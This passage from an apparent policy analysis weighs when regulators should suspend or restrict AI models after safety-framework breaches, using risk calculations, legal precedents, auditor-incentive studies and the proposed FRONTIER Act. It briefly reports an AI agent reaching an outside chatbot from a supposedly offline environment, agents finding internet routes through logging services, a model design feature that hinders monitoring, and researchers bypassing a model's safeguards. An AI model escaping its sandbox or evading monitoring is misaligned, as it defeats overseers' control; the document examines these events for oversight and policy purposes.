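Skipping a weaker check matters less. Suppose the safety committee in Breach C would have refused half of all defective models and 5% of sound ones. Its approval would have lowered the risk of a defect from 2% to about 1.1%, so skipping the review leaves the risk roughly twice as high. The late report in Breach A is almost no evidence of whether the model is defective.

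For Breach B, 2% may be too pessimistic, because the earlier version of the model passed. If the final round of training had a 0.5% chance of introducing a new defect, the risk would be about 0.7%. But an auditor who finds out why staff skipped the test also learns something about the model, and the reason can raise the risk. Suppose staff skip the test for 5% of sound models and 20% of defective ones, because they have seen warning signs in the defective ones and don't want them confirmed. The risk for an untested model then rises from 2% to about 7.5%.

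### How little a clean record proves

The developer will point out that the model has run for six months without known harm. A statistical rule of thumb for such a record is that after *n* trials without an event, the 95% upper limit on the event's rate is about 3/*n*. If the chance of harm on any day is *p*, the chance of *n* days in a row without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*.

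Ninety days without a harmful event rule out only daily rates above about 3.3%, or about one event a month. Six months without one lower that limit to about 1.7%. Ruling out a daily rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 days without a harmful event, or about 82 years.

Counting requests instead of days doesn't lower the daily limit. A model that answers ten million requests a day answers 1.8 billion in six months, so the upper limit on the risk from each request is tiny, but multiplying it by ten million requests gives the same 1.7% a day.

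Researchers use the rule in drug trials when a suspected side effect does not appear. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cautions that the rule can make some unobserved side effects look more common than they are. A developer could fairly make the same point, since 3/*n* is an upper limit and the true rate may be zero.

The limit also assumes somebody would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no side effects to ask how thoroughly they looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the developer's monitors catch only half of harmful events, the limit doubles. In Breach D, the missing logs remove 42 days from the record, which raises the limit from 1.7% to about 2.2%. Some harm may also take time to appear, since a person who got help with a weapon in July might not use the weapon until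 the following year.

A clean record is good evidence against frequent harm. A defective model that caused harm on 5% of days would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of going six months without an incident. But if it caused harm on one day in 10,000, it would have a 98% chance of doing so, and a clean record would lower a 2% chance of a defect only to about 1.97%. A clean record is therefore weakest as evidence against rare disasters, which safety frameworks mainly address.

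### When a suspension pays for itself

Comparing the danger with the cost of a restriction takes five quantities:

- *q* is the chance that the model has the defect.
- *p* is the chance, if it does, that the defect causes harm on a given day.
- *L* is the loss if that happens.
- *r* is the share of the risk that the restriction removes.
- *C* is the daily cost of the restriction to the developer and its users.

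Multiplying *q* by *p* gives the chance of harm on any day. Multiplying that by *L* gives the expected loss per day, much as Basic v. Levinson weighed a merger's probability against its size. A restriction removes only a share *r* of this loss, so it is worth imposing if

*q* × *p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

For Breach B, let *q* be 2%, *p* be 1 in 10,000 and *L* be $100 billion. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.0001 × $100 billion, or $200,000 a day. A full suspension that removes all the risk but costs $5 million a day would cost 25 times as much as it saves. If the developer could remove 90% of the risk by switching off one function for $50,000 a day, the restriction would be worthwhile, because it would reduce the expected loss by $180,000 a day.

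The best response depends on the assumptions. The table adds each response's daily cost to the expected loss that remains, so the best response in each row is the one with the lowest figure.

| Assumptions | No restriction | One function off | Full suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $200,000 | $70,000 | $5 million |
| The model passes a retest (*q* = 0.21%) | $21,000 | $52,000 | $5 million |
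| The model fails a retest (*q* = 27%) | $2.7 million | $320,000 | $5 million |
| Switching off the function removes only 20% of the risk | $200,000 | $210,000 | $5 million |
| Harm is ten times as likely (*p* = 1 in 1,000) | $2 million | $250,000 | $5 million |
| The defect is certain and *p* = 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $10 million | $5 million |

The developer should switch off the function before the retest and can restore it if the model passes. Because the model will most likely pass, the retest would reduce the average total cost from $70,000 to about $41,000 a day. A $200,000 retest would therefore pay for itself in a week.

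A full suspension is justified only if it is better than both the partial restriction and doing nothing. Here it costs $4.95 million a day more than the partial restriction and removes only the last tenth of the risk, so it is worthwhile only if the expected loss exceeds $49.5 million a day. In the table, even a failed retest doesn't raise the expected loss that far. However, that row assumes the partial restriction still removes 90% of the risk after testers find a defect, which may not hold if the developer did not anticipate that defect when it chose which function to switch off.

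### Between a full suspension and none

The idea of matching the restriction to the danger comes from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, which adapts the way cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. They list five kinds of measure that a developer can combine:

- It can bar particular users, or close the model to everybody except an approved list.
- It can cap the number of requests, users or applications.
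- It can weaken the model by filtering its answers, shortening the text it can handle at once or stopping customers from training it further.
- It can forbid high-stakes uses, or cut off web browsing and other tools.
- It can withdraw the model completely, if necessary until an independent reviewer approves its return.

In one invented scenario, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, and users build autonomous agents that somebody turns against a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everybody except approved customers whose work is critical to safety, such as emergency services. In another scenario, the company considers keeping approved customers connected but decides against it because attackers could break into their accounts. How much risk a restriction removes therefore depends on how easily people can get around it.

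O'Brien and colleagues mostly considered companies that had discovered dangerous behaviour or misuse. Those companies have some idea of what to restrict, whereas the developer in Breach B has to work it out from the purpose of the missing test. If the test covered biological weapons, blocking advanced biology questions is a sensible precaution. But if it looked for a general tendency to deceive users, the danger isn't confined to one function, so a partial suspension may remove little of the risk.

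Companies already use several of these measures. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people after finding a problem with the content, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company released its Gemini 4 Argon model only to a restricted group.

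In October 2026, OpenAI replaced a full pause with a narrower restriction, though on training rather than deployment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that the company had paused training of its most advanced models after an agent reached an outside chatbot from a supposedly offline environment, then resumed it without internet access. OpenAI had already cut connections after the Hugging Face break-in, but kept some for services such as logging. When it set AI agents to look for weaknesses, they found ways to get limited internet access through almost every one of these services. A developer that claims to have removed 90% of a risk should therefore have somebody try to get around the restriction.

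A company may also be unable to restrict access narrowly. In June 2026 the American government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new filter to stop a technique that outside researchers had used to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic reports that the filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often, which counts as a drawback of the restriction. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't measure how much of the total risk the filter removes.

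Written procedures are less developed than the tools. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked for documented ways to limit usage, suspend a customer, retire a model version and shut down a whole platform. It found that four vendors offered these only in part. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that the industry still needs tested instructions on when to withdraw access or return to an earlier version. NVIDIA's framework, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, mentions returning to an earlier version and discontinuing a model, but only "if significant misuse risks emerge". A skipped test alone would not meet that condition, or the halting conditions in other frameworks.

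### Models that anyone can download

None of these measures works well once a developer has published a model's weights, because people can run their own copies without the developer's filters or permission. Microsoft had a breach much like Breach B in April 2024. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded the model, and they put it back online.

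At least one company, OctoAI, was also selling access to the model by then. Its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reports that OctoAI began hosting the model almost as soon as it came out. OctoAI, an outsider, tested the model for toxicity after the developer had lost control of it.

In the formula, publishing the weights brings *r* close to zero, though not necessarily all the way, because running a large model for many people takes a lot of computing power. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the companies renting out the hardware could help identify and shut down dangerous copies. This would do little to stop someone running the model on their own machines. Stolen weights create the same problem for a developer that never meant to publish them.

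This makes a missing test much more serious before publication than after it. If the weights from Breach B would stay in use for five years, the expected loss at $200,000 a day is $365 million, and a test that catches 90% of defects could avoid about $330 million of it. Delaying publication for three days to run the test would cost $15 million, even at $5 million a day. That daily cost was far too high to justify suspending a model that the developer could restrict or withdraw later.

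### Guesses and rare catastrophes

One objection is that nobody knows the inputs. If *p* is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss in Breach B falls from $200,000 to $2,000 a day, and even the partial suspension is not worth its cost. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that catastrophic risks from AI are highly uncertain and have no direct precedents. The retest improves the estimate of *q*, but not the estimates of how often a defective model would cause harm or how bad that harm would be.

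One can work backwards from the cost of stopping to the chance of disaster that would justify it. Switching off one function for $50,000 a day is worthwhile if the chance of a $100 billion disaster on any given day is above about 1 in 1.8 million. A full suspension is better than doing nothing if that chance is above 1 in 20,000. Experts will still disagree, but they only have to judge whether the risk is above or below these figures. A regulator could also set *p* and *L* for each kind of test in advance, so that a developer that skipped the test could not choose convenient values afterwards.

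A related objection is that one enormous loss can determine the result of the calculation. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, $100 billion represents 10,000 deaths. O'Brien and colleagues were concerned with disasters that might kill several million people. Three million deaths would be a loss of $30 trillion, which raises the expected loss in Breach B to $60 million a day and makes a full suspension the best choice. But a disaster 300 times as large is presumably also less likely, and if *p* falls by the same factor, the expected loss is again $200,000 a day.

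With a large enough *L*, the calculation would also justify suspending models that followed every rule. With *L* at $30 trillion and *p* still 1 in 10,000, a model that passed its test has an expected loss of about $6.4 million a day, more than the cost of suspending it. In that case the developer's rules are inadequate, and a compliance audit is the wrong way to address the problem. To isolate the effect of a breach, an auditor can compare the model with one that passed. In the original example, the breach accounts for about $179,000 of the $200,000.

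Relying on averages also understates the case for stricter rules, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $10 million. Few companies could pay $100 billion in compensation, and no payment helps people who have died. A regulator could reasonably give irreversible harm extra weight, provided it announces the weight beforehand and applies it to every developer.

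### People who rely on the system

A suspension can cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a model could lead to deaths in some industries, and they expect dependence to grow as more people use models for sensitive work. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses could rely on either. In Breach B, customers have had six months to build the model into their work. The model is also 98% likely to be sound, so 49 out of 50 suspensions in such cases would interrupt a harmless service.

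These losses belong in *C*, and they can be much larger than the developer's lost revenue. If suspending the model would stop a hospital from reading scans, the regulator should count the delayed diagnoses. But the developer can reduce these losses in advance. O'Brien and colleagues recommend contracts that allow for restrictions and require important users to have a substitute ready, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. When Fable 5's new filter blocks a request, for example, Anthropic sends it to an older model. Drawing on the June shutdown, *The Weekly Inference*, published by the law firm Steptoe, similarly advises firms not to let anything critical depend on a single model.

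A hospital's dependence on the model is therefore a good reason to keep it connected while the developer restricts everybody else, but a weaker reason to leave the model fully available, especially if the developer never prepared a substitute.

### When small breaches become normal

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. A seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. Earlier flights had returned with damaged seals, and NASA had come to accept the damage because nothing worse had followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people start to regard an unsafe practice as normal if it does not immediately cause a disaster. Twenty-four shuttle flights had returned safely before that launch, but by the 3/*n* rule that record excludes only failure rates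 above about 12% per flight.

A regulator that estimates the expected loss from each breach separately could make the same mistake. Suppose a developer must run two independent tests, each as good as the one in Breach B. A model that passes both has a 0.02% chance of a defect, and the expected loss is about $2,000 a day. If the developer skips either test, the expected loss rises to about $21,000 a day, which is too little to justify a $50,000 restriction. Two auditors who each find one missing test, and assume that the developer ran the other, would both decide not to restrict the model, even though the expected loss with both tests missing is $200,000 a day.

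Vaughan's account is easier to apply after a disaster than before one, because organisations tolerate many small departures from their rules that never cause harm. Suspending a system for each of them would be expensive, and the calculation for a single breach cannot show whether the deterrent effect would justify the expense. A cheaper precaution is to keep a list of every open breach and recalculate the total risk whenever an auditor adds one. In the two-test example, the second missing test would then count for about $179,000 a day instead of $19,000, and the developer would have to restrict the model until it had run at least one of the two tests.

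## How the rule changes the behaviour of developers, staff and auditors

A suspension rule also affects future breaches. It influences whether managers who expect an audit think a safety step is worth its cost, and whether employees who know that someone missed a step mention it.

### What a skipped step costs the developer

A developer that cares only about money will skip a step if the saving exceeds the expected cost of getting caught, which is

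chance of detection × chance that the sanction applies × size of the sanction

Suppose a capability test costs $2 million, an auditor would notice a missing test half the time, and the sanction costs the developer $10 million. If any breach the auditor finds triggers the sanction, skipping the test has an expected cost of 0.5 × $10 million, or $5 million, so the developer runs it. If the auditor must also prove that the breach had an effect, and can do so in 5% of cases, the expected cost falls to $250,000 and the developer skips the test. To deter this, the sanction would have to exceed $80 million. Even if every detected breach is sanctioned, $10 million is too little to deter the developer when auditors notice fewer than one missing test in five.

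The developer can also influence the 5%. In Breach B, it tested an earlier version of the model, and nobody can show what the missing test would have found without running it. In Breach D, anyone who deleted the monitoring logs also deleted the evidence most likely to prove misuse. If the regulator has to prove that a breach had an effect, the developer gains by not finding out. Requiring the developer to prove that the breach had no effect, as the prosecution must under Chapman, gives it a reason to run the test.

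Economists also have an argument for the outcome test. According to a law-and-economics reference work on FindLaw, people take too much care when the legal standard may be too high, but take the right amount if they pay only for harm that proper care would have prevented. In a second model, where people either obey a rule or break it, excusing those who break it reduces compliance. The first result depends on wrongdoers paying for the harm they cause, and few AI companies could do that after a catastrophe.

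Excessive sanctions are still a problem because developers write their own frameworks. If staff have a 10% chance of accidentally missing an extra test, promising that test has an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.5 × $10 million, or $500,000, on top of the price of running it. A developer can avoid this cost by promising less, so suspending systems for every breach could lead to weaker frameworks unless the law sets a minimum list of tests.

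### Deliberate and careless errors in court

Criminal appeals offer some evidence of how an outcome test works over many cases. *Harmless Error* (Landes and Posner, 2001) presents an economic model of the harmless error rule and tests it on more than 1,000 defendants who appealed to federal courts between 1996 and 1998. In the model, the more likely the jury was to convict without the error, the less likely the error is to count as harmful. If juries would have convicted in 95 out of 100 similar trials anyway, the error can have produced at most five extra convictions, compared with up to 50 if they would have convicted in only 50.

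Landes and Posner found that courts were more likely to reverse a conviction for a deliberate error by a prosecutor or judge than for a careless one, probably because a prosecutor who breaks a rule on purpose expects to gain from it. Courts forgave prosecutors' errors more often than judges' errors, partly because a judge's errors probably influence jurors more. The working paper by Posner and Landes (2000) adds another reason, which is that a judge who let a prosecutor's error pass has quite likely let an error by the defence pass too.

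An outcome test can therefore treat deliberate breaches more harshly without a separate rule about intent. But *Sentence Reduction as a Remedy for Prosecutorial Misconduct* (Starr, 2008) reports that the harmless error rule led courts to refuse reversal in 87% of the 1,222 cases Landes and Posner reviewed. In roughly half of those refusals, the judges did not decide whether an error had occurred, since any error would have been harmless. *Should We Rethink Harmless Error?* (2020), a post by the American Judges Association, argues that errors "keep repeating themselves" as a result.

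The model also suggests that developers whose AI systems have always passed by a wide margin would take advantage of an outcome test, because they, like a prosecutor with a strong case, risk little by breaking a rule. They could skip testing several times without consequences, then skip it on the first system that would have failed.

Automatic sanctions, by contrast, can make enforcers reluctant to find violations. Courts have generally understood the Supreme Court's decision in Batson v. Kentucky to require a new trial whenever a prosecutor excludes jurors because of their race. According to Starr, lower courts could no longer call this error harmless, so they accepted more of the prosecutors' excuses and found fewer violations. An AI regulator that had to suspend a popular model for every breach might similarly decide that a missing test was not a breach.

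Starr proposes shorter sentences as an intermediate remedy that judges would be more willing to grant, and argues that a milder but much more likely penalty may deter more. In the AI example, if the regulator imposes a $100 million suspension for only 3% of the breaches auditors find, the expected cost is $1.5 million, which is less than the cost of the test. If it instead imposes a $5 million fine for 90% of them, the expected cost is $2.25 million, which is enough to make the developer run the test.

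Supporters of a strict rule can reply that a credible threat seldom has to be carried out. *Perfecting Issue Preservation*, an article in the Texas Law Review, considers whether making the side that benefits from an error responsible for preventing it would reduce errors without more reversals. But it accepts that reversals might increase significantly. For AI, the first few cases would matter most, because developers will not believe the threat if the regulator backs down when a hospital objects.

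### Why people report their own mistakes

An auditor will miss many breaches unless the company reports them. Suppose the developer in the example discovers that its staff accidentally missed a test. If it reports the breach, it pays $10 million for certain. If it keeps quiet, it has a 50% chance of paying nothing, so the expected cost is $5 million.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out a solution in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). People who report their own breaches pay slightly less than the expected sanction for keeping quiet, which here means just under $5 million. Anyone considering a breach still faces almost the same expected sanction, and the authority saves the expense of investigating those who come forward.

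The discount can also be too large. The table shows the developer's cheapest choice before a $2 million test and after an accidental breach. It assumes that the regulator cannot tell a deliberate breach from an accident.

| Charge after a report | Before the test | After an accidental breach |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Run the test ($2 million) | Keep quiet ($5 million expected) |
| $3 million | Run the test ($2 million) | Report it ($3 million) |
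| $1 million | Skip the test and report it ($1 million) | Report it ($1 million) |

Only a charge between $2 million and $5 million would both deter the developer from skipping the test and lead it to report the breach if it did skip it. The regulator could set a lower charge if it also made the developer run the missing test, because that removes much of the saving. Under the outcome test, no charge achieves both aims. Keeping quiet has an expected cost of only $250,000, so the developer will report only if the charge is below that, and a charge that low would not deter it from skipping the test.

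Since the 1970s, American aviation has used leniency to encourage reports. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident, but United had warned only its own pilots. The FAA set up a national reporting scheme, then asked NASA to run it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports.

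The FAA will generally not fine pilots or suspend their licences if they report a breach to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover deliberate breaches, crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the past five years. The FAA may still record the violation.

AI regulators could copy the pilot reporting scheme's leniency more easily than its anonymity. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, but only a few companies build frontier models, so a report about a missed test could identify the company even without naming it. The scheme mainly protects individuals, whereas suspending an AI deployment penalises the company. Even if the regulator would not punish an employee for reporting a missed test, the employee may still have good reason to fear an employer whose product is taken off the market.

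### Auditors whose clients pay them

The prospect of a suspension also puts pressure on auditors, especially if the developer chooses and pays them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines this pressure in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year. The regulator could close a plant, and in the year before the study it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that some auditors did not take all the measurements.

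The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly left about half of them under the old system and changed the rules for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees for each audit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
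- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeats.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, and most of their figures were just below it. When the colleges measured the same pollutant, 59% of readings were above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms.

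The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the readings vary. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants seem to have made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

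This supports a graded rule for AI, provided the audits are honest. Developers would probably avoid the breaches that lead to suspension and take less care over the others. The regulator would therefore have to make suspension the penalty for breaching any step that guards against serious danger.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not randomise its timing. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Repeating a measurement suits some AI breaches better than others. A second auditor could retest the model in Breach B, but could only reread the same emails and minutes in Breach C, the release without the safety committee's review.

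### Outside assessors and the dismissals at OpenAI

AI companies still control much of what outside assessors see. OpenAI chose its own assessors, as industrial plants did under Gujarat's old system, and negotiated their contracts. An assessor that hopes for more work has a reason to call Breach C a significant deficiency instead of a material weakness, especially if the harsher grade would take the client's main product off the market. The proposed FRONTIER Act includes rules on auditors' pay.

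Auditors' access improved during 2026, with exceptions. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", including office space and internal tools. Anthropic employees should share information with them, except about model architectures, the internal designs that the company considers especially likely to leak. OpenAI ran a trial in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

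Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, gives both sides. Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation, said the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the company objected to her opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

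OpenAI denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that the three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company as saying that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI was investigating a leak about a design feature that could make its Astra model harder to monitor. The researchers deny leaking it. Security staff had found disappearing messages on their phones, which they could have used to hide a leak or out of ordinary caution.

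The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. OpenAI has not said what information it believes the three mishandled, and it may have legitimate reasons for keeping the details private. The researchers say they never received a written explanation. Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI has not done so, and METR was one of the four organisations it gave access to in November.

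Wang's stronger concern, in a reaction on X quoted by The Hans India, was that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". This could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because colleagues who do not know what the researchers did wrong cannot tell which conversations are safe. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers. A company could reduce the fear by listing in writing what staff may tell an auditor, and by giving written reasons to anyone it dismisses over such contact. Auditors could also interview a random sample of employees, so that managers could not easily tell who had revealed a breach.

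### Leniency, concealment and repetition

A regulator can reward an honest report without ignoring the danger. If the developer in Breach B reports the missing test, it deserves a smaller fine, but reporting doesn't make the model safer. The regulator should still restrict the model if the risk justifies it, and lift the restriction once the model passes. Reporting would still benefit the developer, because the model could be tested sooner and the regulator would have less reason to check all the developer's other records first.

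To earn the discount, developers also have to report a breach before an auditor announces a visit, because otherwise they would wait for the announcement. A deadline that starts when an employee discovers the breach, like the ten days in aviation, prevents this only if the company cannot pretend it discovered the breach later. Dated staff messages would be useful evidence of the discovery date, which is one reason for an auditor to examine them.

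A developer that conceals a missing test should face a larger sanction because concealment makes detection less likely. If it lowers the chance of detection from 50% to 20%, the sanction must rise from $10 million to $25 million to keep the expected cost at $5 million. The regulator could also keep a restriction in place until an auditor has verified the developer's other safety evidence.

Repeated breaches are harder to judge. A second missed test after a developer has promised to fix its procedure suggests that the fix failed or was never made. But a developer that searches carefully for its own mistakes will find more of them, and one that already has a breach on record has more to lose by reporting the next. The regulator could therefore increase the sanction only when a developer repeats the same kind of breach after the deadline for fixing it. Self-reported breaches should count as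 repeats too, or a developer could skip the same test every year and avoid the heavier sanction by reporting it each time.

Leniency may also apply to the company but not to the person responsible. The executive in Breach C knew that the safety committee had not reviewed the model, so he should not benefit from a rule meant for honest mistakes. The company could have benefited if another employee had noticed the missing review in March and the company had promptly told the regulator. By September the auditor had found the breach, so it was too late for the company to earn a discount by reporting it.

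## What United States AI laws and bills attach to an audit finding

The fullest U.S. proposal for auditing AI developers is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require every large developer to undergo a compliance audit once a year, but the findings would have no automatic consequences. A fine, a court order or a suspension would each require a separate decision by someone other than the auditor.

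### What the auditor reports

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and divides their developers by size. A large developer has had revenue above $50 million over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and "comply with" it, the same wording as California's SB 53. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. That would make it harder for a developer to avoid breaches by promising very little.

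The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may access records, systems and staff, although the developer can forbid copying or restrict note-taking. In the audit report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, list and explain any "material deviations", and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

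The bill defines neither "substantially complied" nor "material deviations". Auditors could borrow definitions from financial auditing, but they might choose different ones. In the invented case, the late report (Breach A) would probably not count as a material deviation, while the test on the wrong version (Breach B) and the missing committee review (Breach C) probably would.

The developer must comply with the framework, but the auditor checks only whether it has substantially complied. A company could therefore get a favourable audit report and still break the law by filing a form late. The Attorney General would have to decide whether to sue over that, perhaps without seeing the whole audit report. The developer must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, but the Attorney General can demand only the redacted version.

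### How large the fines could be

A developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and each day the violation continues counts as a new violation. For Breach A, the report filed three days late, the maximum would be about $3 million.

The penalty for Breach B is harder to calculate because the bill does not make clear whether a skipped test is a single violation on the day of release or one that continues until somebody runs the test. The maximum is $1 million under the first reading and had reached about $180 million by September under the second.

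In the earlier example, the test costs $2 million and an auditor would notice its absence half the time. If a court can fine the developer at most $1 million, a developer that cares only about money will skip the test, even if auditors would catch every case. If the fine can reach $180 million, the expected cost of skipping the test is as much as $90 million. Congress could settle which maximum applies with one sentence stating that a missing test remains a violation until the developer runs it.

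Even a daily fine may not persuade a developer to withdraw a model. In the earlier calculation, a full suspension cost $5 million a day, so a developer would save money by paying a fine of $1 million a day and leaving the model on, unless a court ordered it to stop.

### Whether a court could stop the model

The Attorney General may also ask a court for an injunction "ensuring compliance" with the section of the bill that contains the framework and audit duties. The attorneys general of states that have opted in to receive developers' safety reports may do the same. The injunction provision does not mention suspension, so whether a court could order one may depend on how the developer worded its framework.

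If the framework forbids the developer to offer any model that has not passed its tests, each day of use is a new breach, and the developer can comply only by withdrawing the model until it passes. If the framework only requires a test before release, the developer in Breach B missed its chance to comply in March, and a judge could order it to run the test now while customers keep using the model.

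Judges have treated similar requests differently in environmental cases. In TVA v. Hill (1978), the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because completing it would have destroyed the habitat of an endangered fish, and no milder order could have satisfied the Endangered Species Act. In Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo (1982), the Navy lacked the pollution permit the law required for bombs that fell into the sea during weapons training off Puerto Rico. The trial judge told the Navy to apply for a permit but let the training continue because he found no appreciable harm to the water. The Supreme Court held that he had the discretion to do this.

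Breach B resembles the Navy's case in that the developer can comply late without stopping first. But the judge in Puerto Rico had evidence that the bombs were not damaging the water, and the developer failed to collect the equivalent evidence about the model.

A developer resisting a stop could also point to the bill's rule for emergency orders. If somebody defies an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary, a court must order compliance without asking whether irreparable harm would otherwise follow. The framework section contains no such instruction, so judges would presumably weigh the danger to the public against the harm a stop would do to users, as they usually do before granting an injunction.

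Under the bill, federal officials may restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. A U.S. Attorney General who asked for a stop over a breached framework would therefore have to show that the breach was serious without arguing that a catastrophe was imminent. This limit applies to federal officials, so a state attorney general could make that argument.

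The developer might also comply with the court order by removing the rule it broke from its framework. After Breach C, for instance, it could delete the committee review that the executive skipped, and it would only have to publish a justification within 30 days. It would still owe fines for the earlier breach, and its framework would still have to meet the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. Those requirements would need to include the important tests and reviews to stop developers from deleting them.

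A compliance injunction could therefore stop a deployment, most plausibly if the framework bars the use of untested models and the developer refuses to run the test. If the developer is willing to correct Breach B or C within days, a judge would more likely set a deadline. For Breach A, the regulator already has the report, so a judge could only order the developer to file future reports on time.

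### A ban for missing registration

The bill's plainest ban on deployment depends on a fee and a filing, not on safety tests. Under section 4(k), a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has paid the fee and filed a current disclosure statement listing the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts.

A privately held developer must renew its statement by the day of any material change, which would probably include a new investor with 5% of the company. Read literally, the ban means that a developer that filed a day late would have operated all its frontier models unlawfully until it filed. But the specific fine for this breach is $10,000 a day, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking a safety framework, and the developer can end the breach by filing.

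The Under Secretary has no express power to refuse or cancel a registration because of a bad audit. Under Section 4(k), the government therefore learns who is building frontier models but gains no power over a developer that skipped a test. Congress could change that by making renewal conditional on a plan to correct every material deviation. The ban would then work like a nuclear plant's licence, under which the plant must shut down if it misses a repair deadline.

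### Verifiers and their recommendations

Very large developers would also have to hire a verifier, a private organisation that the government licenses to judge whether their safety measures are good enough. The review would be ongoing, with a report at least every six months. The measures would pass if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

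The verifier must report any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness" and recommend corrections. The bill does not define these terms, which are also used in financial auditing. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The developer must send the Under Secretary that opinion and a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving the original report.

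New information can start a faster process. In Breach B, a verifier that had approved the model because of the earlier test might learn about the final round of training and conclude that its approval no longer held. It would have to report this to the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days. The developer's response would reach the Under Secretary within another 21 days.

It is less clear what happens if the developer refuses to make the corrections. The developer must describe its response on time or risk fines of up to $1 million a day, but no provision expressly requires it to carry out the verifier's recommendations. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". These rules may concern only the verifiers' own failings, since the instruction appears in a list of rules about licensing verifiers, but another passage mentions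 "corrective action obligations" in a way that suggests developers have them too.

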